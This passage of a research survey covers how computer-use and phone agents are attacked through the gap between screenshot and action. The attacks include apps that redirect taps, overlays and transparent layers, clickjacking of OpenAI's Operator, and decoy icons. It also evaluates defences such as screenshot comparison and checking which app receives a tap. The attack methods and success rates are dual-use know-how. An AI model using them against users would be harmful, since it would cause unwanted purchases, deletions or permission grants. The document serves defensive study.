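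| Type of attack | Combinations | Succeeded | Failed | Agent couldn't do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One redirected tap | 48 | 47 | 1 | 0 |
| Several redirected taps | 42 | 33 | 7 | 2 |

According to Qian and colleagues, a single redirected tap reached its target every time with all six agents. The one failure in the first row was with AutoGLM, where the attack got past the tap but failed at the confirmation required to remove an app.

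Most of the failures in the second row had accidental causes, such as two items that overlapped on that phone's screen, so they don't show that some agents are safer. The success rate for longer attacks may be too high, because the researchers chose target apps they knew would keep their state.

The researchers measured the observation-to-action gap for five of the agents, with ten runs of each of three tasks. The average gap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar average of 6.51 seconds on desktops.

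The two fastest agents averaged 4 to 6 seconds between seeing the screen and acting, and the other three averaged roughly 10 to 15, yet an attack that redirected a single tap worked on all five. Making an agent two or three times faster would therefore reduce accidental mismatches but wouldn't stop a deliberate switch, which takes less than four seconds.

Reading an app's structure didn't help either. Droidrun and AppAgent choose a component from a list but then tap the coordinates of its centre, so the tap is no longer tied to that component. Midscene had the same weakness on the web.

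Confirmation dialogs protected less well when the context on the screen made them look expected. The agents then approved a deletion in 34 of 60 trials, compared with 1 of 60 otherwise.

### Thinking longer and using fewer apps

A developer might make an agent think longer before a risky action, or have a second model review the plan. Qian and colleagues warn that forced reasoning delays widen the gap between the screenshot and the action. They report no separate experiment on this, but extra thought after the screenshot delays the action just as any other pause would. If changes happen at random, once every five minutes on average, lengthening the gap from 10 to 30 seconds raises the chance of a change during it from about 3% to about 10%.

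Longer thinking may still catch a bad plan, and it adds to this risk only if the agent then acts on the old view. An agent could think for as long as it needs, then look at the screen again and make only a quick comparison before tapping.

Restricting an agent to certain apps can also backfire. A restricted agent that finds itself in an app outside its list treats this as an error and takes the quickest way back to the app it came from. The researchers found that this makes its behavior more predictable, so the dishonest app can redirect another tap. They give no figures for restricted agents, but in their main tests of longer attacks, three of five agents returned to the first app every time, and the other two did so about 46% of the time.

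In one run, an agent found Google Photos open, concluded that it had failed to launch the right app, and went back to the home screen to try again. In its recorded reasoning, the agent didn't consider whether its last tap had changed anything in Google Photos. After an unexplained switch, an agent should first find out what its last tap did, because that tap may already have caused a purchase or deletion.

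The restriction fails because it limits what the agent plans to do, but doesn't control where its taps land. An agent told not to use the shopping app can apply that rule only when it next looks at the screen, after it has already tapped. An operating system that refused to open the shopping app during the task would prevent the switch.

### Checking which app receives the tap

Qian and colleagues explain why existing defences miss the attack, but don't build or test a new one. Malware scanners look for harmful code, and the malicious app contains little more than an ordinary command to open another app. None of the 67 scanners on the VirusTotal service flagged it. Overlay detection misses the attack because the second app is fully visible. Filters for malicious instructions find nothing because the text in the first app is harmless, and the agent's decision is correct for the screen it saw.

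The claim that the app needs no sensitive permission fits the single-tap attacks best. Some of the longer attacks also used notifications, and the analysis tool MobSF rated the request for notification permission as dangerous.

A more direct defence would check which app is about to receive the tap. Let Owner(*p*, *s*) be the app whose window receives a tap at point *p* when the phone is in state *s*. The agent would go ahead only if

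Owner(*p*, observed state) = Owner(*p*, state just before the tap).

This condition is weaker than requiring an unchanged Bind, since two different buttons can belong to the same app. But it should cause few false alarms, because a refreshed advertisement or a new message inside the app doesn't change the owner. If the agent opens another app itself, its next screenshot records the new owner.

The check has to look up the window under the tap, not just the main app on the screen, because an incoming call can appear as a banner over a messaging app while the messaging app remains the main app. As on the web, the screen can still change between the check and the tap.

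Tying the tap to a component, as an element action does, is more precise because it also covers changes within one app. But Qian and colleagues point out that identifiers are often missing or inconsistent in complex apps, which is one reason many agents use coordinates.

The operating system could also refuse a tap headed for the wrong app, and Android already contains code for this. Android Open Source Project's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission* describes a mode in which software sending an artificial tap also specifies the app that should receive it, using the number Android assigns to each app. In a copy of the code in OmniROM's *Reland*, from a modified version of Android, the system compares that number with the number of the app that owns the window where the tap would land. If they differ, it drops the tap and reports a "target mismatch". If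 the software specifies no app, Android delivers the tap as usual.

Much like the Unix remedy, this leaves almost no time for a switch between the comparison and the tap, because the same part of the system does both. However, Android's developers added the mode for software tests, and an ordinary app can't get permission to send such taps. Google or a phone maker would have to make the mode available to agents.

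The table compares the three remedies. Nobody has tested them against action rebinding, so the entries follow from how each one works.

| After the screenshot | Agent checks the receiving app | Software presses a specified component | Android refuses a tap for the wrong app |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes app opens the shopping app | Stops the tap, unless the switch comes after the check | Stops the tap | Stops the tap |
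| The notes app puts "Delete all" where "New note" was | Misses the change | Presses "New note" in its new place, or nothing | Misses the change |
| A website in the browser swaps two buttons | Misses the change, because both belong to the browser | Presses the right button, if the browser lists it | Misses the change |
| The same component gets a new label | Misses the change | Misses the change, unless it also compares labels | Misses the change |

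None of these remedies helps if the agent looks again and decides to continue in the second app. Qian and colleagues saw this happen when the first app opened a page of system settings. The agents often gave the first app accessibility access, which can let an app read the screen and control other apps, apparently because they assumed the task required it. Each tap went where the agent intended, so there was no mismatch to detect.

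### Google's framework for phone agents

The paper reports no response from Google, phone makers or the agents' developers, and a web search for its title finds no public reply from them. One of its authors works for the phone maker Honor.

Google was already working on a framework that removes part of the problem. Three months before the study first appeared, Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) described the framework and noted that a call, alarm or notification could disrupt a slow agent. The framework lets an assistant preinstalled on the phone run apps on a separate display in the background, according to Google's *Android Computer Control*. The user first gives permission, and each session covers up to six specified apps. A call arrives on the user's own display, so it should no longer intercept the agent's tap.

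The assistant still taps at coordinates, according to *android intelligent os core modules* (utzcoz, 2026), a developer's reading of the Android source code. Under a strict policy, only the apps specified for the session can open on the background display, so the notes app couldn't bring up a shopping app that the user hadn't approved. But the policy depends on a feature setting, and with that setting off, almost any app can open there. A copy of the code from e Foundation, which develops another version of Android, also lists a "relaxed" policy.

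Even the strict policy would allow a switch between two of the specified apps. If the user asked for a note and a grocery order in the same session, a tap meant for the notes app could still reach the grocery app.

The framework also sends the assistant a signal meant to indicate that the screen has settled. In the version that utzcoz examined, this signal comes two to three seconds after the last input, whether or not the screen is still changing.

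Android's AppFunctions feature avoids taps. An app's developer lists functions that an assistant may call, such as finding photos in a gallery. The assistant's request specifies the app and the function, and Android delivers it to that app regardless of what is on the screen. A switch therefore can't redirect the request, but the feature works only with apps whose developers have added these functions.

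Android 17, which includes a framework for agents, reached Google's Pixel phones on June 16, 2026, and other makers were due to follow from late in the third quarter, according to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise*. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says that Android blocks this automation in work profiles and that companies can turn it off entirely on phones they fully manage. Computer Control is open only to preinstalled assistants, so it doesn't protect users who install one of the six open-source agents themselves. Those agents would need their own check on which app receives each tap.

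## Desktop windows that appear before the click: comparing screenshots as a defence

On a desktop, any program can open a window over a button that an agent is about to click. In April 2026, Wenpeng Xu of the University of California, San Diego published *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, which tests a simple defence. Just before each action, the harness takes a second screenshot and compares it with the one the model used. If the two differ too much, the harness cancels the action. Xu calls this Pre-execution UI State Verification, or PUSV. It wraps around the command that sends the click, so a developer can add it without changing the model or the applications.

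The screen has several seconds to change between an agent's screenshot and its action. Xu ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks in an Ubuntu virtual machine and measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With only ten tasks, the average is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 9 seconds). The gap also depends on the task, and it averaged 4.06 seconds on a simple checkout page.

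### Overlays, raised windows and invisible layers

In each of Xu's trials, a program already running in the user's session changed the screen in one of three ways while the agent was deciding what to do. A visible overlay is a new window that opens on top of the others. A raised window is hidden when the agent takes its screenshot, then comes to the front and covers the target. An invisible page change puts a transparent layer over a web page, which receives the click and sends the order form to the wrong address.

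The table shows how often each change misdirected the agent when PUSV was off, with 45 trials for each figure.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible overlay, full screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Raised window | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible page change | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Qwen3.6-plus missed the raised window every time, but only because it clicked 5 to 20 pixels below the window's lower edge. The window covered the spot where Claude usually clicked, and its lower edge was 295 pixels from the top of the screen. GPT-4o clicked roughly 50 pixels lower than Claude on average, and some of its clicks landed inside the window. Xu expects that moving the window to suit each model would bring the attack's success rate back to nearly 100%. The transparent layer covered the whole page, so small differences in where the models clicked didn't matter.

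Smaller overlays didn't misdirect any of Claude's clicks. A banner in the corner left the target uncovered. When a dialog opened in the middle of the screen, Claude usually reported that it couldn't continue and didn't click. It must have looked again to know about the dialog, so those trials don't test acting on an old view.

Xu also designed a benchmark, DesktopTOCTOU-Bench, with 50 scenarios, ten each for file operations, communication, system settings, data access and administrator rights. In one scenario, a click meant to save a file deletes something instead. The success rates above come from only six tasks, three of them on the same checkout page, so they don't show how agents would perform across the benchmark.

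### Two pixel comparisons and a window list

PUSV has three layers, which run in order, and any one of them can cancel the action.

The first layer compares a patch of 160 by 160 pixels around the planned click, in shades of grey. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are. As *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) explains, SSIM multiplies three terms, which compare the images' brightness, contrast and structure. In its usual form, the last two terms combine into one:

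SSIM = [(2*m*₁*m*₂ + *C*₁) / (*m*₁² + *m*₂² + *C*₁)] × [(2*s*₁₂ + *C*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *C*₂)]

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average brightness of the two images, *s*₁² and *s*₂² are the variances, and *s*₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software normally calculates this for a small neighbourhood around each pixel and averages the results, which gives a score of 1 for identical images.

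PUSV cancels the click if the score is below 0.92. Xu chose this threshold using 50 trials without an attack, in which the score stayed above 0.97. The score fell to 0.632 with a full-screen overlay and to an average of 0.540 with a raised window.

The second layer covers the rest of the screen. It counts the pixels whose grey value has changed by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, and cancels the action if they make up more than 0.2% of the image. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the limit is about 4,150 pixels, the area of a square 64 pixels wide. A blinking cursor or a clock changes far fewer pixels than that. The corner banner changed 1.1% of the pixels and the central dialog changed 8.9%.

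The third layer compares the list of open windows with the list from the time of the first screenshot. It cancels the action only if a new window's title contains one of five terms, such as "security", "alert" or "warning". A new window called "Meeting reminder" would pass. The raised window also passed because, according to Xu, it was already on the list while hidden.

### What PUSV stopped

With Claude, PUSV stopped every visible overlay and every raised window, but almost none of the invisible page changes.

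| Change | Trials | Stopped by the patch comparison | Stopped by the rest-of-screen comparison | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner banner | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Central dialog | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Full-screen overlay | 45 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Raised window | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Invisible page change | 45 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The whole check took less than 0.1 seconds, about half of it for the new screenshot. Xu avoided using a second AI model for the comparison because that would have added about 5 seconds to every action.

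The other two models gave nearly the same results. The only miss was in a run where Qwen took 35.2 seconds to act on a screen with a full-screen overlay. The overlay had closed itself after 30 seconds, so the click could no longer hit it.

The patch comparison missed 15 of the full-screen overlays, although an overlay of that size should change any patch. With PUSV off, the overlay misdirected 30 of 45 actions, which also leaves 15. One of the three tasks was to run a terminal command, so the agent probably typed in those 15 trials and there was no click to compare or misdirect.

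PUSV stopped 180 trials, but judging by the trials without it, about 75 of those actions would have gone wrong. The corner banner and central dialog account for 90 of the stopped trials, and neither had misdirected a click without the defence. With Qwen, PUSV cancelled every click in the raised-window trials, though none would have hit the window. The results show that PUSV detects large visible changes well, but they don't show how well it distinguishes dangerous changes from harmless ones.

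### Changes that alter no pixels

The transparent overlay left the page looking the same. PUSV stopped only one of these trials, because a small browser animation elsewhere on the screen triggered its second layer. The animation would have done so without an attack too.

No better way of comparing screenshots would fix this. Any such method receives two images and decides whether to cancel. If an invisible change leaves the second image exactly as it would have been without the change, the method has the same information in both cases and must treat them alike. In terms of probability,

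P(cancel | invisible change) = P(cancel | no change).

The method can therefore catch more invisible changes only by raising more false alarms on unchanged pages, whether it uses SSIM or a large vision model. Invisible layers also don't require a malicious program on the user's computer. They can be advertisements that intercept clicks, which Wu and colleagues mimicked with a transparent frame in RealGUINoise.

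### Visible changes that are too small

PUSV can also miss a change that a person would notice, because the first layer's score is an average over 25,600 pixels. A structural difference at the click point may therefore not trigger that layer, though Xu writes that any such difference would. If the score fell to zero in one area and stayed at 1 elsewhere, that area would have to cover 8% of the patch, or about 2,050 pixels, to bring the average down to 0.92.

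In an earlier example, an "Add post" button became "Post all". Suppose the label is 55 pixels wide and 12 high, and SSIM uses neighbourhoods of 11 by 11 pixels. The new text then affects the score in an area of 65 by 22 pixels, or 5.6% of the patch. Even if the score there fell to zero on average, the patch would score about 0.94 and the click would go ahead. The second layer would also miss the change, because it excludes the patch. This is an estimate, and Xu's trials include no changed labels.

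A total that rises from $79 to $94 would probably pass as well, because two digits elsewhere on the page take up a few hundred pixels, far fewer than 4,150.

Other changes can pass because of how SSIM works. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) warns that the index can give unexpected results even in simple cases. If the brightness of a plain grey patch drops from 150 to 100, only the first term changes, and the score is 2 × 150 × 100 / (150² + 100²), or about 0.923, which just passes. Both pixel layers also ignore color, so they would miss a status light changing from green to red if the two colors had the same grey value.

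The threshold is less safe than it appears, even for a raised window. Xu gives a margin of at least 0.28 between the threshold and the highest score during an attack, but that figure is based on average scores. Individual scores for raised windows ranged from 0.41 to 0.89 across models and tasks, so the smallest margin is only 0.03. The highest scores probably came from models that clicked lower, since the window then covered less of the patch.

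### Would the second layer have been enough?

Xu concludes that PUSV needs several layers because none is sufficient alone. Xu says the second layer misses the raised window because the change lies entirely inside the patch that the layer leaves out. The published coordinates contradict this. Claude clicked at (140, 247), and the patch extends 80 pixels in each direction from that point.

| Area | Horizontal | Vertical | Pixels |
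|---|---|---|---|
| Raised window | 100 to 310 | 215 to 295 | 16,800 |
| Patch around the click | 60 to 220 | 167 to 327 | 25,600 |
| Part of the window inside the patch | 100 to 220 | 215 to 295 | 9,600 |
| Part of the window outside the patch | 220 to 310 | 215 to 295 | 7,200 |

The part outside the patch makes up 0.35% of the screen, above the 0.2% limit. The second layer would have cancelled the click if at least 58% of those pixels had changed by more than 20 grey levels. The window was red, so on a white or other light page nearly all of them would have changed that much. If the second layer ran alone, there would be no need to leave out the patch, and the whole window covers 0.81% of the screen, four times the limit.

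The second layer alone would therefore probably have stopped every overlay and raised window in the trials with Claude. The window list added nothing in those trials either, because the pixel comparisons stopped all of these changes without it. The patch comparison is still worth keeping for small changes at the target. A pop-up of 60 by 60 pixels over a button changes at most 3,600 pixels, too few to trigger the second layer, but it covers 14% of the patch.

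### How many false alarms?

PUSV raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but that is a small sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a rule of thumb: if something doesn't happen in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. For 30 trials, that is 10%, and an exact calculation gives 9.5%. The 50 earlier trials can't count toward this test because Xu chose the threshold to fit them.

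Like wrong clicks, false alarms add up over a long task. The table assumes that they are independent of one another.

| False alarms per action | 20-action tasks with at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

A researcher would need roughly 600 consecutive actions without a false alarm to show that no more than about 10% of such tasks would be interrupted. Xu estimates that adapting the thresholds to another desktop takes about 30 trials. That may be enough to find workable values, but not to show that false alarms are rare.

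If the agent responds to a cancellation by taking a new screenshot and trying again, a 5% cancellation rate adds about one attempt to a 20-action task, or roughly 7 seconds at the average gap. If each cancellation waits for the user's approval, nearly two-thirds of these tasks will need the user at least once.

The true rate also depends on what else is on the screen. Xu measured normal background activity on a clean Ubuntu desktop. A small video or animated advertisement would easily exceed 4,150 pixels and could block every click while it played. A real chat notification as large as the test banner would cancel the action too, though the banner itself never misdirected a click. A malicious program could also stop the agent from working by repeatedly changing part of the screen.

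### Comparing windows instead of pixels

A more thorough comparison of windows avoids some of these false alarms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, describe an interface from Microsoft Research that lets an agent combine code, accessibility data and mouse clicks. Before a coordinate action, its layout guard compares the following with the last screenshot:

- the size of the desktop
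- the visible windows and the order in which they overlap
- the active window
- the windows at the point of the click

If any of these has changed, the guard blocks the click and returns a new screenshot, so the model can choose new coordinates straight away. In a recorded example from the word processor LibreOffice Writer, the guard rejected a batch of actions before sending any of them. The model looked at the new screenshot, revised its coordinates and completed seven actions.

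This guard should detect a raised window, whatever its title, because a hidden window that becomes visible changes both the set of visible windows and their order. A video playing inside a window wouldn't trigger the guard, but it would also miss a banner that pushes "Place order" down a web page, because the browser window stays where it was.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole interface on OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of desktop tasks. With GPT-6 Astra, it scored 72.4%, compared with 68.8% for a similar interface called CUA Driver. The comparison doesn't isolate the guard's contribution.

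### Why would an attacker need the agent?

The attacks that Xu tested start with a malicious program already running in the user's session. Such a program may not need to trick an agent. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, the Microsoft programmer Raymond Chen (2023) discusses a reported security flaw that required the attacker to change a user's configuration file. He asks what the attacker has gained, since someone who can change the user's files could simply put a program in the folder that Windows runs at startup.

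The objection is strong for the system that Xu tested, which uses X11, the older display system for Linux. Kerrisk (2012) explains in *XDC2012*, a report on a developers' conference, that X11 isolates users from one another but does not isolate a single user's programs from one another. Any program in the session can read what the user types, capture the screen and send input to other programs. A malicious program could therefore click "Place order" itself, or record the user's password, without waiting for an agent.

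The best reply is that an agent may have rights that the malicious program lacks. Wayland, the display system replacing X11, doesn't let programs generate input that appears to come from the user, according to the Linux news site LWN. If the user has given an agent special permission to click in other programs, a program without that permission could gain by misdirecting the agent's clicks. The agent would then be a confused deputy, as on Android. But Xu's trials don't test this situation, so they can't show how often the attack would work on Wayland.

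Comparing screenshots also helps when there is no attacker, because it would stop the agent from clicking an ordinary dialog or notification that appeared just before the click.

Another approach is to give the agent its own desktop. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes separate user accounts for agents and a contained workspace with its own desktop. In the first preview version, this workspace runs in a separate Windows session, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*. A program in the user's session should therefore be unable to raise a window over the agent's target. The separation doesn't protect against programs running inside the workspace or changes to a web page the agent opens there.

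### Combining pixel, window and DOM checks

Xu suggests adding a fourth layer that compares the DOM before and after the model's decision, but didn't build it. The table shows what such a combination should catch, assuming PUSV's pixel thresholds, the layout guard by Wang and colleagues, and a DOM monitor like the one Jiang and colleagues built for browsers. Nobody has tested the three together.

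| Change during the gap | Pixels | Windows | DOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window comes to the front over the button | Yes | Yes | No |
| A system notification opens in a corner | Yes | Only if the system lists it as a window | No |
| A banner pushes "Place order" down the page | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Add post" becomes "Post all" | Probably not | No | Yes |
| The total on the page rises from $79 to $94 | No | No | Yes |
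| A transparent layer covers the page | No | No | Depends on what it monitors |
| The shop raises the price only on its server | No | No | No |

The transparent layer is hard even for a DOM monitor to detect. In Xu's trials, the layer was already in the page and only its display setting changed. Jiang and colleagues' examples of monitored attributes don't include `style`, which can control that setting, though their size monitor might still detect the layer when it appears. A hit test just before the click would be more direct.

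DOM checks also work only in browsers. A small change in a mail program or a settings window could pass all three checks. The interface by Wang and colleagues partly fills this gap for element actions. It looks up the element in the current accessibility data. If the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, the interface rejects the action and doesn't look for another element with a similar name. This protection is weaker in programs that supply incomplete accessibility data.

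None of these checks catches a grounding error. That requires a different kind of check, such as the classifier in a later section.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If the three checks were independent and each had a 2% false-alarm rate per action, they would interrupt 70% of 20-action tasks. Some of those interruptions wouldn't need a new decision from the model. Chen and Wang's controller can keep a pending action or update its position or value, and it goes back to the model only if the action itself is no longer right.

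## Overlays, pop-ups and decoy icons: does more accurate grounding help?

Comparing two screenshots can't reveal a trap that was already on the page when the first was taken. For example, a transparent payment button may already cover "Place order", or a decoy icon may sit beside the right one. Nothing changes between observation and action, so the checks in the previous section allow the click.

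More accurate grounding, which lets a model locate buttons more precisely, gives some protection against visible decoys but none against an element that the screenshot doesn't show.

### Clickjacking

Web users faced this problem, known as clickjacking, long before agents did. *Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a page with a transparent Facebook "Like" button on top of a "claim your free iPad" button. A visitor who tries to claim the iPad clicks "Like" instead, and Facebook tells the visitor's friends that the visitor likes the page.

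The researchers sort such attacks by what the page manipulates. The last column applies their categories to agents.

| What the page manipulates | Example | Would it work on an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The target | The page covers the recipient and amount of a payment but leaves "Pay" visible | Yes |
| The pointer | A fake cursor shows the visitor the wrong position | Rarely, because most agents send a click to a position or element without watching the cursor |
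| The timing | A window appears under the cursor between the two halves of a double-click | Yes, and an agent's longer gap makes it easier |

A site can protect itself by refusing to appear inside other sites' pages. This works for a bank's payment form but not for a "Like" button, which Facebook designed to appear on other sites. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a defence called InContext, which works as follows:

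1. A site marks an element as sensitive.
2. When the user clicks it, the browser takes a screenshot and cuts out the area where the element should be.
3. The browser draws the same element by itself on a blank surface.
4. If the two pictures differ, something is hiding or altering the element, and the browser cancels the click.
5. The browser also ignores the click unless the element has been fully visible and still for a minimum time.

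The picture comparison added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click. The researchers tested the waiting time separately, in a trial where a permission window appeared halfway through a double-click. Without a defence, 43 of 90 people gave a stranger access to their Google data. With a 250-millisecond wait, 2 of 91 did, and with a 500-millisecond wait, 1 of 89 did. None of the attacks in the user trials hid the target, so the trials don't show how well the picture comparison works.

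InContext doesn't protect people who can see the button and click it anyway. In a fast clicking game, 83 of 84 people clicked a "Like" button that appeared as the next target. Later researchers also found ways around browser rules based on InContext. The five attacks in *Clickjacking Revisited* exploit human perception and succeeded between 20% and 99% of the time.

For an agent, the picture comparison is more useful than the wait, because the wait is much shorter than the typical gap between observing the screen and acting. An agent's browser could make the comparison before every click, even on sites that haven't marked their sensitive elements, but this would raise more false alarms. ClearClick, a Firefox tool that checked all embedded content from other sites by default, wrongly flagged clicks on some ordinary sites.

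### Operator and the blog button

In July 2025, Jones and colleagues at Microsoft described a clickjacking test on OpenAI's Operator. They built a blog page with one visible button, "Enter the blog", and lined it up with an invisible payment form from another site. The user asked Operator to enter the blog and summarize the latest post. When Operator clicked the button, the form received the click and made a simulated payment from the user's logged-in session. Operator didn't ask for confirmation, and nothing in the screenshot suggested a payment.

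The case study shows that perfect grounding doesn't help here, since the click landed on exactly the button the user's request called for. It gives no success rate.

The researchers name two causes. The first, TOCTOU, doesn't fit the page they describe, because the form was in place from the start. In the notation of the first section, Bind is the payment form both when the agent looks and when it clicks, so a fresh screenshot would have made no difference. The second, that the payment site couldn't tell the agent's click from the user's, explains why the site accepted the payment but not why the click reached the payment form. Their finding from the first section, that agents don't check a button's action against its label, explains the click better.

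Chromium's check would probably have allowed the click too, because the form was at the click point both times. Playwright's hit test should have stopped the click if the agent had specified "Enter the blog" as its target. The payment site could also have prevented the attack by blocking other pages from embedding it. Jones and colleagues recommend that sites ask the user to log in again before a payment, and that agents use limited permissions that the user can withdraw.

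They reported the problem to OpenAI and say the Operator team has since added protections. They don't describe the protections, so it is unclear whether Operator now checks which element will receive a click.

### How a model learns to find a button

To score a grounding model, researchers draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the correct element for each instruction and count how often the model's point falls inside:

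accuracy = (number of points inside the correct box) / (number of instructions).

On the checkout page, a click at (1000, 500) lands inside the box for "Place order" and scores 1. A click at (960, 535) lands in the empty space below it and does no harm, while a click on "Add express delivery" costs the user money, but both score 0.

Early multimodal models were poor at giving coordinates. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking* explains how developers worked around this with numbered marks, the Set-of-Marks method from the first section. They used a small model to find the elements, but the large model can't choose a button that the small one has missed. Newer models usually give the coordinates themselves.

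Small targets are still hard to locate. According to *AdaGround* (2026), the median target is 24 pixels on its shorter side in ScreenSpot-Pro, a test on professional desktop software, and 85 pixels in the easier ScreenSpot-v2. Many systems therefore zoom in on a promising part of the screen and look for the target again. *MHVF* (2026) lists published scores for one older model, OS-Atlas-7B, that range from 31.0% to 49.7% depending on the zooming method.

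Developers also train models with rewards for correct clicks. In a common form of this training, the model answers the same instruction several times, and each answer's reward *R* is compared with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight clicks land in the box, and a hit earns 1 and a miss 0, then *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43. Each hit gets +1.73 and each miss gets −0.58.

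*LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines zooming with rewards. The model proposes a location, and the software marks it with a red dot and returns an enlarged view of the area. The model can then confirm the location, propose another, or reject the instruction because the target isn't there. A correct proposal earns the reward for a hit only if the model confirms it. The method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 47.1% to 60.2%. Without the training, a second look lowered the same model's accuracy on another test, because the model changed correct answers to wrong ones.

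### The leading scores in 2026

*GUI-Lens* (2026), which lets a general model zoom in by stages, has the highest ScreenSpot-Pro score in *MHVF*'s October 2026 list. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) uses rewards to teach a model where to zoom. *GroundAnything* (2026) and *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) report high scores on both ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G, a grounding test with desktop screenshots.

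| System | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with *GUI-Lens* | 87.9% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* | 81.2% | – |
| *GroundAnything* | 76.0% | 81.2% |
| SPARK, from *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| LookAgain-32B, by Zhang and colleagues | 61.5% | 75.7% |

The newest general models may do better still. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state of the art on computer use.

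Small differences in OSWorld-G scores mean little, because researchers use two versions of its instructions. LookAgain-8B scores 73.0% with the original wording and 81.0% with the refined wording.

Icons are harder to find than text. *GUI-Lens* improved icon accuracy with every model tested, but icon accuracy stayed below text accuracy each time. SPARK raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in computer-aided design software from 14.1% to 40.6%, but the model still got more than half of them wrong.

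Some errors would remain even if the model saw the screen more clearly. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) describes a model that was asked to click the "First Name" text box and clicked the words "First Name" above it. When asked for the button above a date, the model assumed that the user wanted to save an activity to their favorites, which the instruction didn't mention.

### Pop-ups and decoy icons

An agent that clicks a deceptive pop-up may have accurate grounding but misjudge what to click. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), agents clicked the researchers' pop-ups 86% of the time on average, but they used much weaker models than current agents do. Pop-ups also lowered scores in the 2026 StressWeb tests, but those scores don't show how often current agents click them.

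Decoy icons test grounding more directly. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added harmless-looking icons to 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. An AI model received the screenshot, the instruction and the correct element, then suggested up to three icons and where to put them. Software found similar icons in a collection of real ones and pasted them onto the screenshot, rejecting any that covered much of the target or looked too much like it. If the model under test still clicked correctly, the process added more icons to the most promising image, for up to five rounds of three attempts.

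The researchers tested 19 models and measured misses (any click outside the correct element) and decoy hits (clicks on one of the added icons). The table shows misses for nine of the models. For each model, it counts only the screenshots that model had answered correctly before the change.

| Model | Type | Missed with chosen icons | Missed with random icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 22% | 3% |
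| Qwen3-VL-32B | General | 25% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 39% | 14% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialist | 33% | 8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Specialist | 38% | 14% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Specialist | 52% | 23% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | Specialist | 49% | 14% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Specialist | 52% | 23% |
| OpenCUA-32B | Specialist | 56% | 29% |

Larger general Qwen3-VL models did better than smaller ones, but this was not always true of specialist models, which developers had trained further on screens and clicks. OpenCUA-32B, for example, did worse than OpenCUA-7B. Models that were better at whole tasks didn't always miss less often either. EvoCUA-32B was the best open-source agent on OSWorld at the time, but it missed more often than Qwen3-VL-32B, which scored lower on such tasks.

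Accuracy on clean screens didn't predict resistance to decoys. The researchers had picked screenshots on which UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B could both find the target, so the two models had almost the same score before the decoy icons were added. With the decoys on screen, one model missed a third of the targets and the other missed half.

These rates overstate the danger of any single screen, because a screenshot counts as a miss if any of up to 15 altered versions misled the model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 6% of targets on the first attempt, 13% within three attempts and 33% within 15. A real website would normally show an agent only one version, but its owner could test versions beforehand on a different model. Icons chosen by testing them on GUI-Owl-7B misled UI-TARS-1.5-7B about as often as icons tested on UI-TARS-1.5-7B itself.

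Decoy hits show more clearly than misses that the icons caused the errors. After UI-TARS-1.5-7B first missed a target, the researchers kept altering the same screenshot. The model missed in 58% of these later attempts whether the added icons were chosen or random, but it hit an added icon in 23% of attempts with chosen icons and less than 1% with random ones. Some screenshots were evidently easy to disturb with any clutter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, hit a decoy at least once on 15% of the screenshots.

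The icons existed only in the image, so the study tests which target a model picks, not what the click would do. To do the same on a live page, the page's owner would have to add a real control. That control would pass a hit test because it would be visible, uncovered and exactly where the agent aimed.

The models also had little opportunity to decline. UI-Venus-1.5 can answer that an instruction is impossible, but Yang and colleagues switched this option off so that it always returned a point. Their results therefore don't show whether it would have detected a problem.

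### What accuracy on clean screens leaves out

A grounding score mostly measures how often a model finds an element that is there. An agent also needs to recognize when the element is missing, covered or duplicated, and more accurate grounding doesn't give it that ability.

| What is on the screen when the agent looks | Does more accurate grounding help? | Could the model decline? | What else could stop the click? |
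|---|---|---|---|
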